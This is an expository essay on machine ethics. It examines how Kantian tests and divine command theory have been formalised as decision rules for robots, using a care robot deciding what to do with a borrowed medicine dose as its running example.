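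From here on, the borrowed dose example uses the first wording. With that wording, the universal law test permits only one action, so the robot must return the dose to Ben.

### Choosing the description

The pair of wordings illustrates a general problem, which is that some harmless maxims fail the test. Suppose Ada's robot collects her prescription at eight in the morning to avoid the queue. If everyone went at eight for that reason, there would be a queue at eight. Even returning a loan can fail if the purpose is to seem more reliable than other borrowers, because nobody stands out when everyone returns their loans. Singh mentions a more serious example, in which a man's maxim is that, being a man, he will marry another man to share his life with him. Critics worry that this fails because there would be no sexual reproduction if all men did the same.

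Kantians usually reply that the maxim is badly worded. Singh reports an alternative in which the relevant circumstance is that the agent loves a man, not that the agent is a man, and this maxim passes. "Go to the pharmacy when it is quiet" also passes, because people would spread their visits over the day. These are better descriptions, but finding them takes knowledge that isn't in the test. In the marriage case, one has to know that people generally marry for love and not just because of their partner's gender.

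If designers may reword a maxim until it passes, they can also get bad maxims through. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". There are too few John Does to damage anyone's trust, so the lie would still work if all of them told it. Changing how the act is described can also let a bad maxim through. Olson points out that a murderer also "destroys a collection of cells", and that a maxim worded this way might pass.

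To prevent tailored circumstances, Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims. This rules out the John Doe case, but it also rules out reasonable considerations such as "when the lender loses little". A designer could still put the same detail into the act or the purpose. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes human moral judgement.

Hooker and Kim have a better reply. They require an action plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning accurately. For example, an ambulance driver might use the siren because heavy traffic is making him late for an appointment with his boss. This happens so rarely that he could still get away with it if every driver in that position did the same. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that it is important to be on time, and the city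 would soon crack down if all ambulance drivers acted on that.

This requirement can be easier to apply to a machine than to a person, because engineers can run the program in other situations and see what it does. It can settle the case of Cleo. If the robot would also break a promise to get Ada a better seat at the theatre, "break a promise when useful" is the right description. If it breaks promises only in the open, to prevent serious harm and with little harm to the lender, the narrower description is right. But a designer can still meet the requirement by writing a narrow rule on purpose, since a robot whose code allows it to lie only to people called Ben does follow that rule. Hooker and Kim can answer that the programmer is the agent, and a programmer who has no reason to single out people called Ben has a more general plan. Somebody then has to find out the programmer's real reasons,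 which the programmer may not report honestly.

### Is the test consequentialism in disguise?

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had failed "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting such rules. If Mill is right, the test is a form of rule utilitarianism.

Korsgaard replies that Kant's word "contradiction" has no meaning on this reading. A defender could say that a rational agent is by definition opposed to bad consequences, and so contradicts itself by willing them. But this definition assumes much of what Kant wants to prove, which is that rational agents must be moral.

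Singh argues that a Kantian program needs less knowledge than a consequentialist one because it evaluates an action's structure and not its consequences. A maxim does have the same form whether it affects one person or a million, but Singh's proof about lying depends on a forecast of what people would believe if everyone lied. Kim and colleagues would survey shop owners to get their forecast. Such forecasts are in one respect harder than an act utilitarian's, because nobody has observed a world in which every borrower lies, while Ada's robot may have good evidence of what will happen if it lies to Ben this afternoon.

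Still, a program can use consequences without being consequentialist. The Kantian program checks only whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it, while a rule utilitarian program must evaluate how good the resulting world would be. Each can forbid something the other allows. The Kantian program forbids collecting prescriptions at eight, but if everyone did so they would each wait a few minutes in a queue, and a rule utilitarian would hardly call that wrong. Conversely, a shopkeeper might turn away customers from a minority because he prefers not to deal with them. If every shopkeeper with this preference did the same, he would still get what he wants, so the maxim passes the practical version of the third step. A rule utilitarian would forbid it because it harms the people turned away.

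If the dose were worth 900 to Cleo instead of 9, "break a promise when useful" would still fail the universal law test for the same reason as before, whereas under a utilitarian rule a large enough benefit can always change the verdict.

Mill's charge has more force against the fourth step. A Kantian would probably object at that step that the shopkeeper might himself need to buy something from people who would rather not serve him. That objection depends on what every rational agent must want. Olson uses only the premise that an agent must be alive to will anything, which would forbid the shopkeeper's maxim only if being turned away could kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version uses happiness, which covers far more cases, but a programmer who encodes it has to specify what happiness requires, as a utilitarian programmer does.

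## What do Kant's humanity formula and his demand for autonomy ask of a machine?

Kant's humanity formula concerns the person an action affects, whereas the universal law test examines a maxim and need not consider any particular person. It requires us to use humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" allows some uses of people as means, such as paying a taxi driver for a ride.

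### Using someone and merely using someone

In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Kleingeld (2020) holds that an agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses that person to reach her end without, as a matter of principle, making this use conditional on the person's actual consent.

*Kantian Trolleyology* (Kahn, 2024) illustrates the definition with Cha, who is tired and sits on Bart while he lies in a sleeping bag. If she mistakes him for a log, she doesn't violate the formula. If she asks him first and he agrees, she uses him, but not merely as a means. If she knows he is there and doesn't care whether he agrees, she uses him merely as a means, even if he then says he doesn't mind. A camera would record much the same thing each time, so a program needs information about the agent's goal, how the other person contributes to it, and whether a refusal would have stopped the agent.

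Not every Kantian accepts the consent account. Kahn objects that Kant applies the prohibition repeatedly in his *Metaphysics of Morals*, and that those passages do not support a consent-based reading.

### Lindner and Bentzen's causal model

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, leave consent out and work with causes and goals. The designer supplies:

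- the available actions, the background conditions and the possible consequences, each of which is true or false;
- an equation for each consequence, which specifies what makes it true;
- the goals of each action;
- the moral patients, including the agent;
- an "affect" relation, which lists the actions and consequences that are good (+) or bad (−) for each patient.

An event $v$ is a but-for cause of $g$, written $v \leadsto g$, if both happen and $g$ would not have happened without $v$. (This definition fails when there is a backup cause. If someone shoots a man who is already about to die of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death.) With $v \triangleright p$ for "$v$ affects $p$", a patient $p$ is an end of action $a$ if some goal is good for $p$ and no goal is bad for $p$:

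$$\text{End}(p) \equiv \bigvee_g \big(\text{Goal}(g) \wedge g \triangleright_+ p\big) \wedge \bigwedge_g \big(\text{Goal}(g) \to \neg(g \triangleright_- p)\big)$$

Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On Reading 1, $p$ is a means if something on the causal route from the action to a goal affects $p$. On Reading 2, it is enough that the action or anything it directly causes affects $p$:

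$$\text{Means}_1(p) \equiv \bigvee_v \Big(a \leadsto v \wedge v \triangleright p \wedge \bigvee_g \big(v \leadsto g \wedge \text{Goal}(g)\big)\Big) \qquad \text{Means}_2(p) \equiv \bigvee_v \big(a \leadsto v \wedge v \triangleright p\big)$$

An action is permitted if every patient treated as a means is also treated as an end. Lindner and Bentzen implemented this test in a Python library called HERA.

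In one of their cases, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice so thrilled. The program reasons as follows:

1. The flowers make Alice happy, which affects her.
2. Celia would not be happy if Alice weren't, so Alice's happiness is a but-for cause of Bob's goal, and Alice is a means on both readings.
3. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, which does nothing for Alice, so Alice is not an end.
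4. The action is forbidden.

If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the rule permits the same flowers. A utilitarian would approve of them either way, since everyone gains. Lindner and Bentzen accept that their rule is demanding. Under it, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among his or her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail. Most people have taken a taxi without that goal, and it seems enough that they paid a price the driver agreed to.

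Leaving out consent also makes the rule too lenient. In another of their cases, a patient amputates his own leg, and the rule permits this because the harm serves to save his own life. The rule would also permit a robot surgeon to amputate the leg of a patient who has refused. Recording the refusal as a further harm wouldn't help, because the patient remains an end as long as the goals are good for him.

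The rule also has trouble with imperfect duties. It permits Bob to walk past while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her. Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that tells the agent to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

Olson criticises the formalisation for resting on an informal and subjective notion of affecting someone. Trolley cases show how much depends on it.

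### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, so that his body stops it. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not, although each kills one person and saves five.

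On the usual Kantian reading, the bystander doesn't use the worker on the side track, because the five would still live if the worker jumped clear. The person on the footbridge does use the heavy man, because the plan fails unless the trolley hits him. Reading 1 gives the same verdicts. Reading 2 also forbids diverting the trolley, because the worker's death is a direct consequence and none of the bystander's goals benefits him.

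Even Reading 1 forbids diverting if the designer records the harm differently. Lindner and Bentzen list the worker's death as bad for him. If they had instead listed pulling the lever as bad for him, he would be a means, because pulling the lever causes the five to survive. They do list the action itself as the harm in their version of the lying promise, where borrowing is bad for the lender.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a harder case, called Loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the worker's body would stop a diverted trolley from killing them. Reading 1 now forbids diverting. Thomson thought it odd that an extra stretch of track beyond the worker could make such a moral difference.

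Kleingeld answers that the verdict in Loop depends on the agent's reasoning. One bystander diverts the trolley to stop it with the man's body, and would also push the man off the footbridge. Another, who has resolved never to use anyone without consent, diverts the trolley after comparing one death with five, and her reasoning doesn't treat the man's body as a means. Kahn replies that nobody in Loop can save the five except by means of the man's body, which is Kleingeld's own reason for condemning the push. This objection is especially serious for a machine, because a program following the second bystander's resolution needs a way to tell that pushing would use the man while diverting in Loop would not. The but-for test can't do this because his body is equally necessary in both cases.

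The humanity formula also requires agents to treat people as ends, so an act can be wrong even if it uses no one merely as a means. For this reason, Kleingeld doesn't conclude that diverting the trolley is right in the ordinary switch case.

### The autonomy principle

Hooker and Kim look for conflicts between people's plans instead. They were reacting to a medical system by Anderson and Anderson that scores how an action affects autonomy, such as +2 for respecting it and −2 for violating it. Suppose a company frames an innocent manager for fraud to please the media and benefit 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation has to score −10,001 to rule out the framing, but −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the score for violating the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people gain.

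Their principle forbids an action plan that the agent must rationally believe interferes with other people's action plans. In the later version by Kim and colleagues, agent $a$'s plan $C \Rightarrow A$ is consistent with agent $b$'s plan $C' \Rightarrow A'$ if

$$\Diamond_a P\big(A(a) \wedge A'(b)\big) \;\vee\; \neg\Box_a P\big(C(a) \wedge C'(b)\big)$$

Here $\Box_a$ means that rationality requires $a$ to believe what follows. So either $a$ can rationally believe that both actions are possible together, or $a$ can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. Suppose you plan to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. I violate your autonomy if I pull you back when the road is clear, but not if I pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because then my reason is that a car is coming and your plan applies only when none is.

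The principle allows for consent. Someone who agrees to possible interference makes it one of the conditions of their own plan, so it no longer conflicts with the plan. The principle doesn't protect unethical plans, so stopping a thief is permissible.

Kim and colleagues defend the principle with an argument from universality. If I take certain reasons to justify violating your autonomy, I must accept that the same reasons would justify you in violating mine. On their view, I would then be deciding not to do what I decide to do. This doesn't look like a contradiction, because a person can plan to go out tonight and also accept that others may stop them in certain circumstances.

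The two approaches give different results because an action can affect someone without interfering with their plans. Bob's flowers don't stop Alice from doing anything, so the autonomy principle permits them. It also permits a machine to tell a supervisor that a patient has refused medication, as long as telling the supervisor doesn't restrict what the patient can do. The patient may not want the supervisor to know, but Hooker and Kim reply that this is a preference, not an action plan.

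At the trolley switch, diverting the trolley conflicts with whatever the one worker plans to do tomorrow. Kim and colleagues count a driver's failure to brake for a pedestrian as a violation of autonomy, so letting the trolley hit the five would seem to violate autonomy too. Neither choice would then satisfy the principle.

### Keeping the dose and giving it to Cleo

| Case | Means, Reading 1 | Means, Reading 2 | Autonomy principle |
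|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers for Celia's sake | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Diverting the trolley | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping the dose | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Giving the dose to Cleo | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

When the robot keeps the dose, its goal is for Ada to have it. The plan works because Ben believes the lie; otherwise he would ask for his medicine back. If the designer records that deception is bad for Ben, he counts as a means on both readings. He doesn't count as an end, because the goal doesn't benefit him.

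When the robot gives the dose away, its goal is Cleo's recovery. Ben goes without, but Cleo would recover just as well if Ben found another dose in a cupboard, so Reading 1 permits giving. Reading 2 forbids giving if the designer writes that Ben goes without the dose whenever the robot keeps it or gives it away. If the designer writes instead that Ben has the dose only when the robot returns it, giving is no longer a but-for cause of his loss, because without the giving, the robot still wouldn't have returned the dose. Reading 2 then permits giving, although the facts are the same.

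Reading 2 can even forbid returning the dose, because Ada goes without it. Unless the designer includes a goal that is good for Ada, such as keeping her word, the robot may have no permitted action.

If Ben plans to take the medicine tonight and has never heard of Cleo, the autonomy principle forbids the robot both to keep the dose and to give it away. But if he knows about her, his plan may lose its protection, because Hooker and Kim also require an ethical plan to create at least as much utility as any other ethical plan available. The dose is worth 4 to Ben and 9 to Cleo, so his plan to take it fails that condition, and the robot can give it away without violating his autonomy. This is a serious weakness, because few people's plans for an ordinary evening maximise total utility, and a principle of autonomy ought to protect them anyway.

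On Kleingeld's account, giving probably fails for a simpler reason. She reports that Kant required a person's actual consent to the use of their property, and Ben agreed only to a loan that Ada would return today.

From here on, the borrowed dose example uses Reading 1, which Lindner and Bentzen think is probably closest to the everyday meaning. Under this reading, the humanity formula permits either action, returning or giving. Lindner and Bentzen's extra principle doesn't choose between them, because it depends on how many people the goals benefit, not how much they gain. The universal law test permits only returning, so a robot that must satisfy both formulas returns the dose.

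### Acting from duty

A robot could pass every one of these tests and still lack the motive Kant valued most, which is duty. He gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not *from* duty, so his action has no moral worth. The same is true of an egoist robot that returns Ben's dose to protect Ada's chances of another loan.

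A designer could have the robot record "because Ada promised" as its reason, but Kant also thought that moral agents are autonomous, meaning they are bound only by laws they give themselves. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argue that robots can't meet this condition because their rules ultimately come from what Kant called an "alien hand", whether engineers write the rules or the robot learns them.

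This part of the argument seems to count against human autonomy too, since people also get their moral ideas from parents and teachers. Benossi and Bernecker have a better version, in which autonomous agents need not invent the moral law but must make it binding on themselves. They say only that robots seem unable to do this. A program like Singh's offers some support for their claim, because it would apply the opposite axiom in the same way if somebody substituted it.

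They also present a dilemma. If a robot's will agreed automatically with morality, the robot would have what Kant called a holy will but still lack autonomy. If its will could conflict with morality, as ours can, it would also need some way to feel the pull of duty. Kant lists four such feelings: pleasure or displeasure at one's own conduct, conscience, love of one's neighbour and self-respect. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, likewise conclude that artificial agents can't be Kantian moral agents in the real sense.

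Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, are more optimistic about what autonomy would mean in a machine. On the Kantian view, ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so an autonomous machine would not become a law unto itself, as people fear. This is reassuring only about machines that are autonomous in Kant's sense, and a machine that merely operates without supervision may not be.

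### Tonkens's argument against building a Kantian machine

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kantian ethics may forbid building a Kantian machine. White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out the argument to answer it. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and a free agent can sometimes act immorally. Machine ethicists want a robot whose program makes it always act ethically, which Tonkens calls "anti-Kantian". If they built a free one, it would have dignity and deserve the same respect as a human being. But they would have made it for their own purposes, and so treated it merely as a means. They would also owe it rights like ours, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

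The charge about manufacture is weaker than it looks, because the reason for creating someone doesn't settle how one treats them afterwards. Parents have often had children partly to help on the farm, and could still love them. A manufacturer could pass Lindner and Bentzen's test by making the robot's own good one of its goals. White goes much further and argues that we are morally required to create fully autonomous machines. But even a manufacturer with good intentions would find it hard to justify *selling* such a machine to Ada.

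A simpler reply is that a care robot can conform to duty without being a moral agent. If so, Tonkens's argument gives no reason to think its makers wrong it. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* likewise concludes that we can't morally want robots capable of immorality, so we can want only robots that simulate moral behaviour. Powers recommends focusing on whether a machine's acts are equivalent to right human acts. Hooker and Kim hold that the moral agent is the programmer, who can act from duty in writing the code.

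Kant's distinction between right and virtue supports this reply. Duties of right, or justice, concern outward actions, and other people can enforce them whatever the agent's motive. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) proposes holding machines to these duties and not to duties of virtue. The proposal would suit a robot that has to return Ben's property. But helping people in need is a duty of virtue, so the robot would have no duty to help Cleo even if it had a spare dose.

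## How are divine commands turned into rules, and who decides what was commanded?

A divine command program only has to look up actions in a list of commands. Working out what a god commanded and turning it into that list is harder, and most of that work happens before the program runs.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, summarize divine command theory as the view that actions are obligatory for humans if and only if God commands them. Programming a robot this way extends the theory, because a robot isn't human. For a precise version, they point to the philosopher Philip Quinn. According to Chandler (2008), in *Is the divine command theory defensible?*, Quinn tried in *Divine Commands and Moral Requirements* to state the theory exactly within several existing systems of deontic logic.

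"If and only if" means that whatever God commands is obligatory and nothing else is. So Ada's promise binds her only if God has commanded people to keep their promises. The default code for the borrowed dose has no such command, so the robot has to return the medicine only because the code counts withholding a loan as theft.

The claim that an act is obligatory if and only if God commands it would also be true if God commanded whatever was already obligatory. Defenders of divine command theory therefore add that an act is obligatory *because* God commands it, but this doesn't change which actions a program would permit.

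Defenders of divine command theory disagree about which moral statuses depend on God. Quinn at first held that they all do, but later followed the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams in limiting the theory to obligation and related statuses such as permission. The limited version is enough for a decision rule, which returns only those statuses. Defenders also disagree about whether obligation depends on what God commands or on what God wills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument for commands. A rational being doesn't intend what it knows won't happen, and an omniscient God knows about every future theft. So God can't intend that those thieves refrain, and if obligation came from God's intentions, nobody would ever violate an obligation. The other side replies that a sincere command also involves intending that people obey it, so the command version has the same problem.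 A programmer has a practical reason to prefer commands, which is that they may be written down somewhere, whereas God might want Cleo to have the dose without ever having told anyone.

Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, identifies wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. He compares this to the discovery that water is H₂O. Atheists use the word "wrong" without thinking of God, just as English speakers in 1750 used "water" without knowing any chemistry. If the identity holds, it holds necessarily, but nobody could discover it by analysing the word. Adams had earlier proposed that "wrong" *means* something about God's commands for some Jewish and Christian believers, but the new version is not restricted to those believers. He specifies a loving God because, if God commanded him to make inflicting suffering his chief end in life, he would not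 say that it was wrong to disobey.

### Proving that an action is permitted

The logical route began with a general method. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, want a robot to perform only actions that it can prove permissible. People first choose an ethical code $C$, which might be utilitarian, Kantian or a form of divine command theory, and translate it into a set of logical formulas $\Phi_C$. They add general truths about such things as time and action ($\Omega$) and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital ($\Phi_D$). The robot may then do $a$ only if

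$$\Phi_C \cup \Phi_D \cup \Omega \;\vdash\; \text{permissible}(a)$$

where $\vdash$ means that a proof exists. They prefer proofs in a style that human overseers can read, and if the logic can't settle a question, a human takes over with an interactive proof system.

Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor applied the method to divine commands in "The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics", a chapter in *Robot Ethics*, edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012). The chapter presents a logic called LRT*, which draws on Quinn and on Roderick Chisholm's logic of requirement. The logic is meant to control a lethal robot "on the basis of perceived divine commands" (the chapter, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book).

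Most deontic logics start from "it is obligatory that". Chisholm started from a relation between two states of affairs, $p\,R\,q$, read "$p$ requires $q$". For example, Ada's promise requires that the dose go back to Ben. A further fact $s$ can override a requirement, so that $p$ requires $q$ but $p$ and $s$ together do not. If Cleo will die without the dose, perhaps the promise no longer requires its return. An obligation is then a requirement that applies and that nothing overrides:

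$$O\,q \;\equiv\; \exists p\,\Big[p \wedge (p\,R\,q) \wedge \neg\exists s\,\big(s \wedge \Diamond(p \wedge s \wedge q) \wedge \neg((p \wedge s)\,R\,q)\big)\Big]$$

The diamond means "it is possible that", so a fact can override a requirement only if it is compatible with meeting that requirement. Without the diamond, the fact that the robot hasn't returned the dose could cancel the requirement to return it.

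To represent divine commands, let $C\,q$ mean that God commands $q$, and add the principle that whatever God commands is required and nothing overrides that requirement. The following derivation is a simplified illustration for the borrowed dose and does not come from Bringsjord and Taylor. Let $l$ mean that the robot lies to Ben.

1. God commands that the robot not lie: $C\,\neg l$. (This comes from the code.)
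2. That command requires that the robot not lie: $(C\,\neg l)\,R\,\neg l$.
3. No fact that is compatible with the robot's honesty overrides this requirement.
4. So the robot ought not to lie: $O\,\neg l$.
5. The robot can't keep the dose without lying.
6. So keeping the dose is impermissible.

Steps 2 and 3 have the same form for every command. All the content comes from step 1, which is assumed without proof, and step 5, which someone has to supply from the facts of the case.

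Step 3 is a strong theological claim. If a designer keeps it, conflicting commands produce conflicting obligations. If the designer drops it, commands become ordinary requirements that circumstances can override, so the logic can represent a religion in which danger to life suspends most other commands.

### Forbidden states

Svegliato and colleagues avoid logic, which they consider hard to use in complex autonomous systems. In their version a code is a set $F$ of forbidden states in a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ is moral if no action it chooses has any chance of leading into one:

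$$\rho_F(\pi) = \bigwedge_{s \in S,\; f \in F} \big(T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0\big)$$

The large wedge means "and", taken over every state $s$ and every forbidden state $f$.

They tested the rule on a simulated car that drives across a city as fast as it can. City streets, county roads and highways have limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On turning into a road, the car sees whether pedestrian traffic is light (80% of the time) or heavy (20%), then drives at the limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. The smaller code forbids "hazardous" states, which means driving above the limit. The larger code also forbids "inconsiderate" ones, which means driving at the limit among heavy pedestrian traffic. The price of morality, as a percentage of what the unconstrained car achieves, was as follows:

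| Forbidden states | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

Since the car's reward measures time, these figures are roughly how much longer each trip takes. They are about what one would expect, since slowing from 85 to 75 on a highway adds 13% to the driving time, and slowing from 35 to 25 on a city street adds 40%. The added time can't fall when the code grows, because a longer list of forbidden states never gives the car a new option.

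Svegliato and colleagues also tried a rule for virtue ethics, in which the car may only copy what a model driver has done. When the model driver was cautious, the price of morality was 21.13%, 22.35% and 27.92%, the same as for the larger code. The figures match because the cautious driver goes at the limit when few pedestrians are about and below it when there are many, which is also the fastest way to obey the code. This suggests that the divine command rule contains little divine command theory. The states on the list came from somebody's view of decent driving, and the program would run identically whoever had chosen them. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks are simplified and may miss nuances of the theories.

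The larger code also has an odd gap. If a highway is full of pedestrians, the car slows from 75 to 65 and drives on, because nothing on the list forbids it.

### A one-in-a-thousand risk

The driving rule works because the simulated car has perfect control of its speed and sees the pedestrians before it accelerates. If a crowd could gather halfway down the road, driving at the limit would always carry some chance of an inconsiderate state, so the car would have to drive below the limit everywhere.

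If every available action, including standing still, carries at least a 0.001 chance of a forbidden state, no policy satisfies the rule. The rule is then unrealizable and permits nothing, even if one action is far safer than the others. Because it only distinguishes zero risk from nonzero risk, it treats a robot that can't avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting somebody the same as one that is certain to hurt somebody.

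The obvious repair is to allow a small risk by replacing "$= 0$" with "$\le \varepsilon$". With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the robot can act again, but if it takes a thousand actions that each carry this risk, the chance that it enters a forbidden state at least once is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A designer could instead limit the total risk over the robot's life, but then what it may do now depends on how much it plans to do later. Either way, "do not kill" has become a limit on the probability of killing, and somebody has to choose that limit because no scripture gives a value for $\varepsilon$. A designer can also leave the formula alone and round tiny probabilities down to zero in the model, but that still means choosing how much risk to ignore, in a place where fewer people will look for it.

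A believer could reasonably answer that "do not kill" forbids killing people, not every act that might end in a death, such as driving to the pharmacy at a sensible speed. This seems right, and it means the designer made the mistake earlier, by translating a command about acts into a rule about states of the world. The designer could instead describe what the robot does and what it intends to do. But that takes the same sort of judgement as writing maxims, and the list of commands had seemed to make that judgement unnecessary.

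### Recording a lie

Lying is a small example of the same difficulty. If a state records only who has the dose, "Ada has it because Ben gave her another day" and "Ada has it because the robot lied" are the same state, so the rule must forbid both or neither. To separate them, the designer has to include in the state whether the robot has lied and whether Ben agreed.

If a lie is recorded in the obvious way, with a marker that switches on when the robot lies and stays on, a single lie makes every later state forbidden and leaves the robot with no permitted action. The formula also covers every state in the model, including those the robot would never reach. Some of these are states in which it has already lied, and from them every action leads to another forbidden state, so even a robot that never lies breaks the rule if the rule is read literally.

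The planning software of Svegliato and colleagues uses a version of the rule that avoids this second problem. It multiplies each transition probability by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so unvisited states don't count. A marker that records only whether the *last* action was a lie avoids both problems. A competent engineer would find these repairs quickly, but they aren't part of the commandment against lying.

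### Four codes for one dose

With the default code, the rule permits the robot only to return the borrowed dose, since this is the only option that breaks neither command. Keeping the dose breaks both, because the robot lies to Ben and withholds the loan. Giving it to Cleo involves no lie, but it counts as theft because it also withholds the loan.

Suppose we add a third command to the code, "give to the sick who ask", and Cleo has asked. Returning would now break the third command, giving would still break the second, and keeping would break all three. The robot has no permitted action, although each command seems reasonable on its own.

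The result also changes if theft covers only taking something without the owner's consent, since Ben handed the dose over willingly. The table gives the permitted actions for each combination:

| Commands | Withholding a loan is theft | Only taking without consent is theft |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie, do not steal | Return | Return, give |
| The same, and give to the sick who ask | None | Give |

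The two columns contain the same commands, word for word. The longer code either requires the robot to give Cleo the dose or forbids everything, depending on one ruling about a definition.

A command to do something is also harder to write as a forbidden state than a command not to do something. To encode a command to give medicine to the sick, the designer would have to forbid any state in which a sick person has asked for medicine and not received it. If the robot is across town when Cleo asks, the next state is forbidden whatever the robot does. So the command needs a deadline and an exception for days when there is no medicine in the house. It also needs a definition of "sick", or anyone with a headache could get Ben's dose by asking for it.

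### What a bare list leaves out

Religious traditions have people whose job is to decide what a command requires. Rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote a responsum, an answer to a question of Jewish law, about intelligent machines, and the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved it by 18 votes to none. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asks whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath. A list that says "do no work on the Sabbath" doesn't settle whether Ada breaks the command when her robot cooks lunch. Nevins also asks whether autonomous systems should follow ethical principles derived from Jewish law, and whether a robot could perform a mitzvah, a commanded act. The last question bears on the words "for humans", since it asks whether a machine can fulfil a command at all.

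Nevins surveys the technology, considers which legal concepts apply to it, and offers conclusions as models for questions that nobody has asked yet. The responsum includes an argument, which Nevins credits to a colleague, that if autonomous systems came to act with greater moral consistency than people, using them might be mandatory as well as permissible. Because no ancient text mentions such systems, anyone making this argument has to reason from principles, and another rabbi could dispute each step.

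Jewish law also ranks its commands. Danger to life overrides the Sabbath and almost everything else, so it matters how ill Cleo is. The *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century legal code, lets a person in mortal danger take someone else's property, but only if they intend to pay for it. This suggests a fourth action for Ada's robot, giving Cleo the dose and compensating Ben, which the bare list gave no reason to consider.

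Nevins comments in a footnote that "there is no religious reasoning evident in" Bringsjord and Taylor's chapter. This is accurate but perhaps unfair as a criticism, because a logic like theirs is used to derive what follows from a set of commands. Religious reasoning is mostly about what the commands are and how widely they apply, which has to be worked out before anyone can write step 1 of the proof.

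When a code doesn't mention a case, the two formal routes give opposite answers. Suppose the robot films the inside of Ben's flat while it returns his medicine. Neither command mentions filming. The planning rule permits it because no forbidden state results. The logical route does not permit it, because the robot must first prove that filming is permissible, and the code provides no basis for a proof. If a designer adds the principle that whatever the code doesn't forbid is permitted, the two routes agree. The robot could instead refer the question to the human whom Bringsjord and colleagues keep available. For a divine-command robot, that person should presumably be a rabbi, a priest or a jurist rather than an engineer.

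### Which tradition?

Different religions have different commands, but even a shared text can produce more than one code. The Hebrew Bible has authority for all three major monotheistic religions. *Divine Command Theories of Ethics* points out that some of the Bible's commands concern only religious ritual, while others, such as the bans on murder and theft, are clearly ethical, so somebody has to decide which kinds the robot should obey.

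Even if a programmer only copies the Ten Commandments into a data file, someone has to choose the wording. The King James Bible has "Thou shalt not kill", while many modern translations have "You shall not murder". The difference hardly matters for a care robot, but the first version would forbid a robot built to kill from doing so. The second leaves open which killings count as murder, which people have long argued about.

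People in the same household may follow religions with conflicting codes. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that designers could resolve a conflict between stakeholders by requiring the machine to satisfy several ethical frameworks at once. For two codes of forbidden states, this means forbidding everything on either list. If one person's code bans housework on Saturday and another's bans it on Sunday, this works well, and the robot does no housework all weekend. But the method fails when one code requires what the other forbids. If Ben's religion has the default code and Cleo's has "give to the sick who ask", the combined list is the same one that left the robot with nothing to do.

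### The programmer's authority

In divine command theory, a command binds because of who gave it. Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, treats obligation as arising within personal or social relationships, and God as the most important participant in them. Ada may have such a relationship with God, but her robot only has a file of commands, so this account doesn't explain why they would bind the robot.

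A program that loads its rules from a scriptural text will treat a misprint as a command. In 1631 the king's printers in London produced a Bible that left out the word "not", so the seventh commandment read "Thou shalt commit adultery". As far as anyone knows, no reader concluded that God now commanded adultery. Readers took the words to be authoritative only if God had really given them, and they had plenty of other evidence about what God wanted.

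The word "perceived" in Bringsjord and Taylor's description matters for the same reason. The logic can't be used to check whether God gave a command, only to work out what follows if he did. If a commander tells a lethal robot that God wants a village destroyed, the proof that it should attack will be as valid as the proof that it should spare the village would be if he had told it the opposite. The robot therefore obeys God only if the people who select its code do. Bringsjord and colleagues had been open about this dependence on people in their earlier paper, where they wrote of a "human-selected" logic.

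A programmer who turns divine commands into rules doesn't necessarily replace God as their author. Ordinary believers also depend on scribes, translators and preachers, and the programmer could be like a translator who renders a command faithfully without becoming its author. If each rule cited the text behind it and the authority that had approved the reading, a believer could compare the rule with the text. Svegliato and colleagues make a similar recommendation for ethical rules in general, that the user manual should state a machine's moral requirements and their limits.

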